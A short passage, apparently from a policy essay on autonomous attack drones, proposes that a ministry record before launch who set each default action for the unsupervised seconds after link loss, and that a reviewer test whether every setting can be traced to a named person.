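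The unsupervised period is the hardest to document, because the drone can't send its log while the link is down and destroys itself a moment later. The ministry should therefore store on the ground, before launch, everything that will govern those 20 seconds, including the default action and the name of the person who confirmed it. This is also a modest argument for breaking off when in doubt, since the log can be recovered if the drone returns.

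A reviewer can test the records before the drone is fielded by picking ten simulated attacks at random, including a few in which the link failed, and giving the files to an officer who had no part in them. Within a day, she should be able to name the person behind each setting, transfer and default. If she finds that "the system continued" but can't find out who arranged that, the ministry should send the design back.
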